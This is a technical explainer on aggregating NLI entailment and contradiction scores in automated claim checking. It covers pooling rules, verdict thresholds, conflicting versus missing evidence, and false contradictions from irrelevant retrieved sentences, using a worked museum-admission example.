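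A claim checker with three verdicts still has to consider contradiction. The benchmark has only two labels, consistent and inconsistent. A summary sentence that conflicts with the article and one that adds something the article never mentions both count as inconsistent, and a low entailment score catches both. The claim checker has to tell them apart, because the first calls for "refute" and the second for "not enough evidence".

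The test also doesn't show that subtracting contradiction scores is harmless. The histogram variant learned its weights from examples, so it could give little weight to unreliable contradiction scores, which plain subtraction cannot do. In Glover and colleagues' experiments, plain subtraction reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 62.5% on one of the six datasets and made no difference on another.

### Other ways to combine the same scores

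The maximum is one of several formulas for reducing a column of scores to one number. The table shows the results of five of them for the scores of summary sentence 1 and for an invented column of four weak scores.

| Rule | 0.02, 0.98, 0.43, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.30 | One sentence is enough, and weaker ones add nothing |
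| Mean | 0.36 | 0.30 | Only one sentence applies, and any of them could be the one |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.30 | Every sentence has to entail the claim |
| Mean of the top two | 0.71 | 0.30 | Support should appear in at least two sentences |
| Noisy-or | 0.99 | 0.76 | Each sentence is a separate, independent chance of support |

Noisy-or is the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. It multiplies the chances that each sentence fails to entail the claim and subtracts the product from one:

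noisy-or = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Combining four scores of 0.30 as 1 − 0.7⁴ gives 0.76, while taking the maximum gives 0.30, so the choice between the two rules can change the verdict.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when such rules are correct. In one example, two computer programs written for the same task have chances of 0.3 and 0.8 of passing its tests. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is the noisy-or, 0.86. If the stronger program passes every time the weaker one does, the weaker one adds nothing, so the chance is the maximum, 0.80. The mean, 0.55, would be right if 0.3 and 0.8 were instead the chances that a statement is true under two equally likely readings of an ambiguous question.

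The mean therefore has little justification in claim checking, where all the evidence sentences are present at once. The choice between the maximum and noisy-or depends on how the sentences are related. If two sentences of an article say the same thing in different words, the model will probably be right about both or wrong about both. Noisy-or would count them as independent evidence and exaggerate the support. Four scores of 0.30 may only mean that four sentences discuss the claim's subject without settling whether the claim is true.

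If we don't know how the events are related, the probability that at least one occurs can be anywhere from the maximum of the individual probabilities to their sum, capped at 1. For the four weak scores, that range is 0.30 to 1. The maximum is therefore the most cautious value consistent with the pair scores, provided that they are accurate probabilities. Glover and colleagues point out that NLI scores generally are not. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate, so the maximum can be far from cautious when there are many sentences.

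Long documents inflate the noisy-or score more than the maximum. If each of twenty irrelevant sentences has an entailment probability of 0.05, the claim's noisy-or score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, while the maximum is 0.05.

Tammet and colleagues also measured how much choosing the wrong rule worsens predictions. In a simulation of two lines of reasoning that partly shared their evidence, the maximum's probabilities predicted the outcomes worse than the correct formula's by 0.017 bits per question, noisy-or's by 0.024 and the mean's by 0.164. The simulation had only two sources with accurate probabilities, so it is weak evidence for the size of the losses with forty NLI scores, but it does suggest the mean is the worst choice when any one source would be enough.

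Taking the maximum also worked best on real summaries. Laban and colleagues varied how they reduced each column of scores to one number, while still averaging over summary sentences. Balanced accuracy was 55.7% with the minimum, 62.8% with the mean and 72.1% with the maximum. The low figure for the minimum is expected, because nearly every article contains a sentence unrelated to the claim.

The ranking can reverse when the evidence accumulates over a text. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. A simple word-based model scored each paragraph of facts, typically 20 to 25 per case, and several rules combined the scores. The mean reached an AUROC of 0.834, and the maximum only 0.755. No single paragraph had to prove a violation; each gave a hint, and the mean used them all.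 These were not NLI scores, but *An Experimental Study*, which did use NLI, also found that a relevance-weighted sum over five retrieved sentences beat the maxima, though its rule had to weigh support against contradiction as well.

Averaging only the highest few scores is a compromise. To capture support spread over several passages, *R2VC* gives its average of the six highest entailment scores a weight of 0.2, against 0.6 for the maximum. If one passage scores 0.98 and the others 0.02, the top six average 0.18 and the two terms together contribute 0.62. If six passages all score 0.98, they contribute 0.78. The extra term raises the score of a claim that several passages each support in full, even if those passages merely repeat one another. It helps much less when the proof is divided between passages, because each part may be neutral by itself and get a low score, which keeps the average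 low.

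## Separate maxima for entailment and contradiction

To tell a refuted claim from one that the evidence does not address, checkers with three verdicts often compute a second maximum, for contradiction. For a claim and evidence sentences numbered j = 1 to n, *Knowing When Not to Answer* defines

s_ent = max over j of P(entailment, sentence j)

s_con = max over j of P(contradiction, sentence j)

The program searches for each maximum independently. Suppose the claim is "The museum is free to enter" and an NLI model gives these scores to five retrieved sentences:

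| | Evidence sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The museum stands on the north bank of the river. | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Admission to the museum is free. | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Visitors pay 12 euros to enter the museum. | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Residents enter the museum free, and other visitors pay 12 euros. | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
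| 5 | The museum's architect also designed the railway station. | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The maximum entailment score is 0.91, from sentence 2, and the maximum contradiction score is 0.85, from sentence 3.

### A test for scores from different sentences

These two scores add up to 1.76. The three probabilities for a single sentence add up to 1, so maxima that add up to more than 1 must come from different sentences.

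A sum below 1 does not show whether both maxima came from the same sentence. If the search had missed sentences 2 and 4, the maxima would be 0.04 from sentence 1 and 0.85 from sentence 3, for a sum of 0.89. If it had missed sentences 2 and 3 instead, both maxima would come from sentence 4, at 0.48 and 0.42, for a sum of 0.90. To trace each maximum to its source, a program has to store the sentence numbers.

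If the thresholds for support and refutation are both above 0.5, no single sentence can pass both, so a claim passes both only when the model scores one sentence as supporting it and another as contradicting it.

Paraconsistent logic, which is designed to reason with contradictory information, uses almost the same test. *Decoupling Evidence Sources in Paraconsistent Logic* (Nakamura, Drummond and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version in which every proposition has one score for the evidence in its favor and another for the evidence against it. Certainty is the difference between the scores, and contradiction is their sum minus one. For the museum claim, certainty is 0.06 and contradiction is 0.76.

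Nakamura and colleagues work on student assessment, but one of their proofs matters for NLI models that have no neutral output, such as the one released with SelfCheckGPT. They show that if each source's two scores sum to one, taking both maxima never gives a negative value for contradiction, because the value equals the gap between the highest and lowest favorable scores.

In the earlier table of pair scores, one of the two neutral pairs scores 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, and the other scores the reverse. With three labels, both maxima are 0.02, which correctly indicates that there is almost no evidence. Without the neutral label, both maxima are 0.67, so one irrelevant sentence seems to support the claim and the other seems to contradict it.

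### Four rules for the same evidence

Turning the two maxima into a verdict requires a decision rule. The table applies four rules to the museum claim, with illustrative thresholds except in the last row.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction first, thresholds of 0.8 | 0.85 is above 0.8 | Refute |
| Larger score wins, threshold of 0.5 | 0.91 is larger than 0.85 | Support |
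| Margin of at least 0.2 in either direction | 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06 | Not enough evidence |
| Ratio of sums, threshold of 0.52 | 1.47 / (1.47 + 1.32) = 0.527 | Support |

*Knowing When Not to Answer* checks the contradiction score first. It marks a claim as refuted if the maximum contradiction score reaches its threshold, regardless of the entailment score. Otherwise, it checks whether the entailment score is high enough to mark the claim as supported.

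Under the larger-score rule, the larger of the two maxima decides the verdict, provided that it passes a threshold. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this rule with a threshold of 0.5. As printed, the formula compares the maxima of all three labels, including neutral. Sentence 5 would then decide the museum claim with its neutral probability of 0.98, and an irrelevant sentence would decide the verdict in most long documents. The paper explains that the sentence with the strongest sentiment toward the claim decides, which suggests that the formula was meant to compare only entailment and contradiction.

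The ratio uses the scores of all five sentences, not just the maxima. The table weights the sentences equally, whereas the version in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* weights them by relevance. Lowering the weight of sentence 2 from 1 to 0.8 is enough to change the verdict to "not enough evidence", because the ratio falls to 0.495 and neither side reaches 0.52.

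*Knowing When Not to Answer* also uses the margin, but as a measure of confidence. The system chooses a verdict, then withholds it if the absolute value of the margin is below a set threshold. The museum claim would get "refute" with a confidence of 0.06, so the system would withhold the verdict at almost any threshold.

This safeguard can fail when a claim has several parts. The system has a language model split the claim into smaller conditions and mark some as critical. One contradicted critical condition is enough to refute the claim, but the confidence is the largest margin among the critical conditions. Suppose the claim is "The museum is free to enter and opens on Mondays", and the scores for Monday opening are 0.97 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction. The system would refute the claim because of the disputed price, but take its confidence of 0.95 from the undisputed opening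 day. It would report a confident refutation even though the only large margin is for entailment. The paper mentions using the smallest margin instead, which would give a confidence of 0.06.

### Whether contradiction should come first

The paper gives contradiction priority over entailment because it assumes that falsely supporting a claim does more harm than falsely refuting one. In science, endorsing an ineffective treatment is usually worse than failing to endorse an effective one.

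The paper derives a rule from this assumption. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, and suppose it is otherwise false. Supporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of false support. Refuting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of false refutation. Support is the cheaper verdict only if

p / (1 − p) > cost of false support / cost of false refutation

If false support costs four times as much as false refutation, p has to be above 0.8.

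This is a good reason to avoid supporting a disputed claim, but not to refute it. Suppose the conflicting sentences leave the museum claim with a 50% chance of being true, and the penalty is 4 for supporting a false claim and 1 for refuting a true one. The expected penalty is then 2 for support and 0.5 for refutation. The paper sets no penalty for withholding a verdict, so withholding is better than either.

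If withholding carried no penalty, it would be at least as good as answering for every claim, and a system that only minimized penalties would never need to answer. The paper avoids this by also considering the share of claims the system answers. With a small penalty for withholding, such as 0.2, the best policy in this example is to support the claim if p is above 0.95, refute it if p is below 0.2, and withhold otherwise. Strong evidence on both sides would usually leave p between these two thresholds.

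The assumption about how harmful each error is can also be wrong. Wrongly refuting the claim "This medicine is unsafe during pregnancy" means telling a patient that a correct warning is mistaken, which could be far worse than repeating an unnecessary warning. If it is nine times as harmful, the paper's formula favors support whenever p is above 0.1. Contradiction-first would still refute the warning because of one sentence with a contradiction score of 0.85, even if another sentence had an entailment score of 0.91.

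Refuting "This medicine is unsafe during pregnancy" is nearly the same as supporting "This medicine is safe during pregnancy". If false support is the worse error for the second claim, false refutation is the worse error for the first, so no fixed order of checking entailment and contradiction can suit both. Checking contradiction first also lets one false contradiction overturn a correct verdict of support, and irrelevant sentences can produce false contradictions.

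### Conflict and silence

Each maximum can be high or low, so there are four possible states. Different subsets of the five museum sentences produce all of them:

| Sentences retrieved | Maximum entailment | Maximum contradiction | Margin | Sum | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.93 | Support only |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.04 | 0.85 | −0.81 | 0.89 | Contradiction only |
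| All five | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 1.76 | Conflict |
| 1, 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Silence |

The states match the four values of a logic developed by Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn, in which the information about a proposition can indicate that it is true, false, both or neither.

The margin separates the first two states well, but it is close to zero for both conflict and silence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* leaves this problem for future work. The margin is also small in a third situation. If the search returned only sentences 1, 4 and 5, the maxima would be 0.48 and 0.42, and the margin would be 0.06, the same as for all five sentences.

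A checker should respond differently to the two cases. If both maxima are low, a wider search might find a sentence that settles the claim. If both are high, the checker already has relevant evidence, and someone needs to find out why the sentences conflict. Both cases may call for withholding a verdict, but a user who sees only "not enough evidence" can't tell which one occurred. The sum of the maxima easily distinguishes them here, at 0.06 for the first case and 1.76 for the second. The checker can also report both maxima.

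### Why two sentences disagree

High maximum scores for both entailment and contradiction can have several causes. The sources may disagree about the same fact, as when two guidebooks published in the same month give different prices for the museum. The sentences may also describe different circumstances. Sentence 2 could come from a page for residents, a page written before the museum introduced a charge, or a page about another museum with the same name. Or the sources may agree, and the model may have scored one of the sentences wrongly.

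An NLI model often can't distinguish these cases when it receives only a sentence and a claim, without the page's date and title. The claim can be just as vague. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 claims from professional fact-checks, gives the example "unemployment is rising", which doesn't specify a country or a period. Its annotators added missing context to such claims and recorded each claim's date, speaker and most relevant location. For the museum, a more precise claim would be "In 2026, visitors from outside the city can enter the museum free". Sentence 4 would then contradict the claim, and the model would no longer split its probability between two labels.

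Schuster and colleagues found real examples when they compared machine-translated English versions of Wikipedia introductions from up to 11 languages. For the novel *Dracula*, their system's top-ranked discrepancy was a sentence in the French article that contradicted the others about the author's nationality. An editor had added it in January 2017, and it was still there five years later. For Big Ben, the top result was a sentence from the Chinese article that had probably been mistranslated. The model may have scored both sentences correctly, but only the first reflects a disagreement between the original articles.

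### Recording more than two numbers

The simplest improvement is to store the sentences that produced the maxima, with their sources and dates. A reader can't tell from scores of 0.91 and 0.85 why the evidence conflicts, but can look for an explanation after seeing "Admission to the museum is free" next to "Visitors pay 12 euros to enter the museum".

Another improvement is to subtract each sentence's contradiction score from its entailment score before comparing sentences. For the five museum sentences, the differences are 0.02, 0.89, −0.82, 0.06 and 0.00. Sentence 2 clearly supports the claim and sentence 3 clearly contradicts it, while sentence 4 barely counts either way. Subtracting also helps when no sentence is decisive. Suppose one sentence scores 0.55 for entailment and 0.45 for contradiction, and another scores 0.44 and 0.56. The maxima, 0.55 and 0.56, both pass a threshold of 0.5,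 so the evidence appears to conflict. But the differences are only 0.10 and −0.12, so neither sentence is strong evidence.

The checker needs to keep both the highest and the lowest of these differences. For the museum claim, the highest is 0.89, which on its own would hide the contradiction. The highest difference is never lower than the ordinary margin, because the sentence with the maximum entailment score has a contradiction probability no higher than the maximum contradiction score. Replacing the margin with the highest difference would therefore make the checker more likely to support claims.

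Neither change shows how many sentences agree. If twenty sources stated that the museum was free and one stated that it charged admission, the maxima could still be 0.91 and 0.85. A user would probably want to know about such a lopsided split, but counting sentences would not fully solve the problem, since the twenty sources might all have copied one press release.

In their Wikipedia work, Schuster and colleagues take the maximum contradiction score within each article and then average these maxima over the articles. If one of ten articles contradicts a sentence with a score of 0.85 and the other nine have maxima of 0.02, the average is 0.10. If nine articles have maxima of 0.85 and one has a maximum of 0.02, the average is 0.77. A single maximum over all the articles would be 0.85 in both cases.

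They tested this method by altering one sentence in an English article and comparing the article with ten versions in other languages. In 824 tests, the altered sentence ranked first 68% of the time, against 17% for random ordering, and in the top five 89% of the time. When they ranked sentences by lack of entailment instead, it reached the top five only 17% of the time, which was worse than random. The altered sentences still contained correct details, which other articles supported strongly enough to produce high entailment scores. Contradiction scores can therefore add information that entailment scores lack, at least when one text has a specific error and several others contain the correct fact.

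### Reading both sides together

A checker can also use the maxima to select evidence, then run the NLI model again for the verdict. Schuster and colleagues join the sentences with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores into a single premise. The model scores this premise against the claim twice, once with the entailing sentences first and once with the contradicting sentences first. The system averages the two results, which reduces the effect of the order.

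If the system takes two sentences for each label when checking the museum claim, it selects sentences 2 and 4 for entailment and sentences 3 and 4 for contradiction. Sentence 4 gives different rules for residents and other visitors. It would have little effect on the separate maxima, but in the combined premise it could help the model account for how sentences 2 and 3 can both be true.

The method worked well on ContractNLI, a dataset of statements about legal contracts that average about 80 sentences. Without training on contracts, the model had an average F1 score of 0.415 over entailment and contradiction. Rereading one sentence from each side raised it to 0.511, and five from each side raised it to 0.528. Most of the improvement was on contradiction, where F1 rose from 0.257 to 0.404. Five sentences from each side average about 300 tokens in these contracts, within the usual input limit.

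The improvement from rereading almost disappeared once the model had been trained on contracts. Its score rose from 0.637 to 0.639 when it reread one sentence from each side and fell to 0.619 with five. There was also no benefit on DocNLI, a dataset with only two labels. Rereading probably helped the model without contract training mainly by correcting errors in its pair scores. A contract is a single document that is meant to be consistent, so the contract test provides little evidence about sources that really disagree.

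For such sources, a combined premise can also contain sentences that can't both be true. The whole premise is then impossible, and NLI has no label for that. The model still returns three probabilities that add up to one. The highest might be for entailment, contradiction or neutral, but the output no longer shows that there was strong evidence both ways. A checker that combines premises should therefore keep the original maxima as well.

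*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure to order evidence for a human reader. It joins the top two sentences from each side, uses the model to classify them together as entailment or contradiction, and then ranks every sentence by its score for that label. If the model classified the evidence for the museum claim as contradiction, sentence 3 would come first and sentence 4 second. Sentence 2, the best evidence for the claim, has a contradiction probability of 0.02 and would tie with the irrelevant sentence about the river, so a reader who stopped early would never see it.

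Alt and colleagues tested the NLI ranking on 1,000 claims from three datasets. A ranking scores 1 for a claim if the reader finds enough evidence without reading any surplus sentences, and 0.5 if there is one. The NLI ranking averaged 0.31, against 0.47 for ranking by similarity of meaning and 0.75 for the best language-model method. That method chose each sentence based on those it had already chosen.

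The NLI ranking scored 0.67 when one sentence was enough to settle the claim, 0.12 when two were needed and 0.05 when three or more were. Ranking by similarity scored 0.74, 0.39 and 0.19. Alt and colleagues suggest that the NLI model rates a sentence with only part of the proof as mostly neutral, so it gets low scores for both entailment and contradiction. Choosing the wrong label at the start would also ruin the ranking, even for a claim that needs one sentence. Schuster and colleagues had instead found that NLI scores located evidence in contracts better than similarity did, but most sentences in those documents could stand on their own.

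Neither study tests how well the method handles conflicting evidence. The evidence that Alt and colleagues counted as correct never contained contradictions, and they left mixed evidence for future work.

### Separate numbers for conflict and ignorance

A different approach is to calculate conflict directly. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) do this in *EVIDENTIALRAG* for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. For each passage, a small language model divides a total of one between the possible answers and ignorance, the share that the passage leaves undecided. They note that an NLI model could do this instead. For a single claim, entailment would be the share for "true", contradiction the share for "false", and neutral the share for ignorance.

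For two passages, conflict is the sum of the products of shares for different answers, and joint ignorance is the product of the two ignorance shares. For sentences 2 and 3 about the museum,

conflict = 0.91 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.774

ignorance = 0.07 × 0.12 = 0.008

For the irrelevant sentences 1 and 5, conflict is 0.001 and ignorance is 0.921. The two cases had similar margins, 0.06 and 0.02, but their conflict and ignorance scores differ widely.

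The system then merges the two quantities again by adding 60% of the conflict to the ignorance to get an uncertainty score. It answers directly if the score is below 0.35, tells the user that the sources disagree if the score is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and declines to answer if the score is 0.65 or more. Sentences 2 and 3 score 0.47, so the system would correctly report a disagreement, and sentences 1 and 5 score 0.92, so it would decline to answer.

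These results are sensible, but the merged score can still fail to distinguish conflict from ignorance. Suppose two passages each give 0.31 to "true" and leave 0.69 undecided. Their conflict is zero, but their joint ignorance is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48. The system would report a disagreement even though both passages weakly support the same answer. Using conflict and ignorance as separate scores to choose the response would prevent this.

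The order of the passages can also change the system's response, because the system combines them one at a time. Suppose two passages give 0.9 to "free" and another gives 0.9 to "not free", with 0.1 undecided in each. If the "not free" passage comes last, the uncertainty score is 0.54 and the system reports a disagreement. If it comes first or second, the score is 0.19 and the system answers directly.

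Hossain and colleagues still report good results on the part of the question-answering benchmark CRAG where the retrieved evidence is unreliable or contradictory. Their system made unsupported statements in 34.8% of answers, against 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an existing method that tries to detect and repair poor retrieval. It handled disagreements properly in 51.2% of cases, against 35.2%. It also declined to answer more often (39.2% against 25.1%), which probably accounts for part of the reduction in unsupported statements.

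Some of the benefit seems to come from the treatment of conflict. Replacing Hossain and colleagues' combination rule with simple averaging raised the rate of unsupported statements to 47.2%. Adding none of the conflict to the uncertainty score gave a rate of 42.1%, and adding all of it gave 35.2%, about the same as adding 60%. The experiments did not use NLI scores. Hossain and colleagues also note that their system ignores the date, authority and jurisdiction of sources. It can measure a conflict between an old museum price and a new one, but it cannot favor the new one.

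Tammet's theorem prover GK, described in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026), reports four separate numbers for a statement: unopposed support for it, unopposed support for its negation, conflict, and ignorance. It also takes account of where in an argument a conflict occurs. In one example, the evidence that an animal is a bird is 0.5 for and 0.5 against, and a rule states with confidence 0.9 that birds fly. A program that checked for opposition only to the final conclusion would report support of 0.45 for "the animal flies". GK instead reports complete ignorance about whether the animal flies and identifies the disputed premise, that the animal is a bird. A claim checker that splits claims into parts could likewise report which part is in dispute.

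### A verdict for conflicting evidence

Even when a checker detects a conflict, none of the usual three verdicts describes it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", because sources can legitimately disagree about real-world events. It applies to about 6% of the claims in their training and test sets and about 8% in their development set. Their annotators also explained each verdict in writing and could record several answers to a question when sources differed.

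A checker with separate maxima could return this verdict whenever both scores pass their thresholds. With thresholds of 0.8, it would label the museum claim as conflicting and could show sentences 2 and 3 as the reason. A false contradiction that passes the threshold would still make the checker label a supported claim as conflicting, but this is a smaller error than labeling it refuted, as the contradiction-first rule would.

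The two maxima would also miss much of the other half of the category, "cherry-picking", which Schlichtkrull and colleagues use for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. For example, an advertisement might state that the museum offers free entry when it does so for one hour a month. A sentence about that hour would entail the claim, and a sentence giving the normal price would not necessarily contradict it. The entailment score could be high and the contradiction score low, as for a claim that is true and not misleading.

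## False contradictions from irrelevant sentences

NLI models often predict a contradiction between a claim and a sentence about something else, and one such error can set the maximum contradiction score for the claim. Much of the problem comes from the training data, because the people who label NLI pairs usually assume that the premise and the hypothesis describe the same situation. Researchers call this assumption reference determinacy.

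### The shared-situation assumption

In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. That label is correct if both sentences describe the same scene, since a road with a crowd beside it is not lonely. If they describe different scenes, both can be true and the correct label is neutral.

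Bowman and colleagues adopted the assumption because, they argued, annotators would otherwise find contradictions only between sweeping general statements. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" would not contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", because the sentences could be about different boats. But taken literally, the assumption also makes a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradict a sentence about someone's lunch, because the two can't describe the same event. Photo captions mostly avoid such cases, because a worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume that the photo shows one dog and write about that dog.

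Annotators for *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a dataset that pairs single statements with documents, judged from the text whether the statement and document concerned the same thing. This was often hard to tell, except for properties that don't change over time. The annotators found few contradictions, much as Bowman and colleagues had predicted.

Retrieval breaks the assumption because many of the sentences a search returns concern a different person, place or year. *DeFactoNLP* (2018), an early FEVER system, mislabeled a claim about the film *Soul Food* after retrieving evidence from the page about its soundtrack. A model trained only on matching pairs has had little practice recognizing such mismatches, so it may treat any difference in detail as a contradiction.

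### The RefNLI benchmark

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues studied this in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), using claims from FEVER and VitaminC. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim with BM25, a standard method of ranking texts by shared words, and ran a widely used RoBERTa model on every sentence. On FEVER claims, the model labeled sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages "contradiction" much more often than "entailment", whether the claim was true or false.

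They then randomly sampled wrong-page sentences that the model had labeled as entailment or contradiction, and judged 1,143 pairs themselves. Of these, 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions, 37 were entailments and 135 were ambiguous. These pairs make up the RefNLI benchmark.

A pair is ambiguous if its label depends on what a word refers to. For example, one claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the retrieved sentence says that "he" made his in 2009, which is a contradiction only if "he" is Khan. The labels of the neutral pairs don't depend on what a word refers to. In one neutral pair, the claim is "Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits", and the retrieved sentence reports prospective deposits of rare-earth elements at an unnamed location. RoBERTa labeled this pair a contradiction, but the sentence is irrelevant wherever the deposits are, because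 coal is not a rare-earth element.

Chen and colleagues next tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, and several versions of T5, a smaller model that they trained on different NLI datasets. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. They add up to 1,008 pairs per model, so the evaluation evidently left out the ambiguous pairs.

| Model and training data | True contradictions found, of 66 | False contradictions | Precision | Recall |
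| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, all five datasets | 61 | 326 | 16% | 92% |
| T5, all except MultiNLI | 60 | 209 | 22% | 91% |
| T5, SNLI only | 62 | 676 | 8% | 94% |
| T5, MultiNLI only | 62 | 506 | 11% | 94% |
| T5, ANLI only | 60 | 255 | 19% | 91% |
| T5, VitaminC only | 55 | 225 | 20% | 83% |
| T5, FEVER-NLI only | 9 | 134 | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 67 | 37% | 59% |

The model trained on all five datasets found nearly every true contradiction, but five out of six contradictions it reported were false. Training on SNLI produced the most false contradictions, which fits the explanation because SNLI's captions rely most heavily on a shared scene. Training on ANLI worked relatively well, perhaps because its annotation process enforced the assumption least. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that the datasets differ in many other ways.

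Gemini made far fewer false contradictions but missed 27 of the 66 true ones. It is also an old model. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), four newer language models labeled essentially all of 279 pairs neutral after the researchers replaced every premise with the same unrelated mathematical fact. That test was probably easier than RefNLI, where the sentences share words with the claims.

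These figures are not base rates, because RefNLI contains only pairs for which RoBERTa had already predicted entailment or contradiction and is therefore full of sentences that mislead NLI models. About 79% of RoBERTa's sampled predictions were for plainly neutral pairs, but the dataset does not measure how often an ordinary irrelevant sentence causes a false contradiction. It also leaves out sentences from the correct page, where most of the true contradictions would be, so precision in a working fact-checker should be higher.

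The T5 model trained on all five datasets also made 95 false entailments, less than a third as many as its false contradictions. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether an NLI model could tell which statements belonged to a sentence. Statements from elsewhere got average entailment scores of 0.16 to 0.20. The maximum of many such scores could easily pass a threshold of 0.5.

In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that the popular model bart-large-mnli gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, the NLI checker wrongly marked 697 of 1,587 claims about clinical research as contradicted. Its precision on contradictions was 15% and its recall was 89%, much like T5's on RefNLI.

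The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because many of the second system's errors came from its aggregation rule, the ratio that ignores the neutral probability. Its pair scores often classified irrelevant sentences correctly. Among the claims that it should have marked "not enough evidence" but did not, 61.5% had over 90% of their weighted probability on neutral.

### How false alarms add up

A low error rate per sentence can become a high error rate per claim. Suppose a model gives a false contradiction for 3% of irrelevant sentences, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one among n irrelevant sentences is

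1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

If each irrelevant sentence independently has a 3% chance of being wrongly labeled a contradiction, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 14% for 5 sentences, 60% for 30 and 95% for 100. To keep that chance at 5% with 30 sentences, the rate per sentence would have to be 1 − 0.95^(1/30), or 0.17%.

The 3% is only an illustration, but *FACTTRACK* (2024), a system that looks for contradictions in story outlines, allows a rough estimate of a real rate. Only about 3% of its 856,748 pairs of facts truly contradicted each other, judging by a sample that GPT-4 labeled. The system uses one of Laurer's NLI models, trained further on such pairs, and flags the 3% with the highest contradiction scores, with precision and recall of 60%. If 40% of the flags are wrong, about 1.2% of all pairs are false alarms. If errors were independent, about 30% of claims checked against 30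 irrelevant sentences would get a false contradiction, and about 70% of claims checked against 100.

In practice, errors are correlated across sentences because every sentence is scored against the same claim. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) tested models on SNLI after pairing each hypothesis with a premise from another example. One model still matched the original label 50% of the time and another 40.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. They were evidently using the wording of the hypothesis alone. If a claim's wording pushes a model toward contradiction, it does so for every sentence in the evidence.

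This concentrates the errors in fewer claims. Suppose the rate is 21% for one claim in ten and 1% for the rest, which again averages 3%. With 30 irrelevant sentences, the difficult claims almost always get a false contradiction, and the others get one 26% of the time. The overall figure is then 33% instead of 60%. If all the errors for a claim occurred together, the overall figure would be 3%.

Even if the errors are not independent, the chance of at least one false contradiction is at most the sum of the chances for each sentence, here 90%. A developer who wants to guarantee a total of at most 5% can divide 5% by the 30 sentences and aim for 0.167% per sentence. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. If the errors are independent, this target is only slightly stricter than necessary, since 0.17% would be enough. If they cluster, a higher rate per sentence would be acceptable,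 but the developer would have to measure the clustering first.

### What deeper retrieval does to the maxima

Adding a sentence to the evidence can never lower the maximum entailment or contradiction score, as long as the checker keeps the old sentences and their scores don't depend on the new one. If the maximum contradiction score is M and the new sentence's contradiction score is c, the new maximum is the larger of M and c.

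Under the contradiction-first rule with fixed thresholds, more evidence can therefore change the verdict only in certain ways:

- "Refute" stays "refute", because the maximum contradiction score remains above its threshold.
- "Support" can become "refute" if a new sentence has a high contradiction score. It can't become "not enough evidence", because the maximum entailment score doesn't fall.
- "Not enough evidence" can become either of the other two.

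Retrieving more sentences can thus change a verdict from "support" to "refute", but never the reverse. In the museum example, sentences 1, 2 and 5 gave maxima of 0.91 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction, so the verdict was "support". If the search adds "Visitors pay 9 euros to enter the castle" and the model wrongly gives it a contradiction score of 0.88, the verdict becomes "refute", and a hundred further sentences confirming free admission would not change it back. In *EdgeJury* (2026), which compares answers from several language models, one contradicting answer similarly outweighs any number of supporting ones.

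Adding irrelevant sentences can change the larger-score rule's verdict in either direction. But if false contradictions are more common than false entailments, as they were on RefNLI, the added sentences will tend to shift the verdict toward refutation under this rule as well.

Retrieving more text also finds more real evidence, but the gains shrink quickly. In *An Experimental Study*, the top-ranked sentence was evidence for 56% of 166 scientific claims. The top three included at least one evidence sentence for 84% of claims and the top five for 94%, so retrieving more than five could help with at most the remaining 6%. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, searched 500,000 research abstracts and found that the great majority of the relevant ones ranked in the top 20 for their claim. They concluded that going beyond 50 would mainly add irrelevant results.

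Searching repeatedly may not help either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared ways for language-model fact-checkers to control their searches. The agent that searched more when the document collection was harder found complete evidence for no more claims than a single search did.

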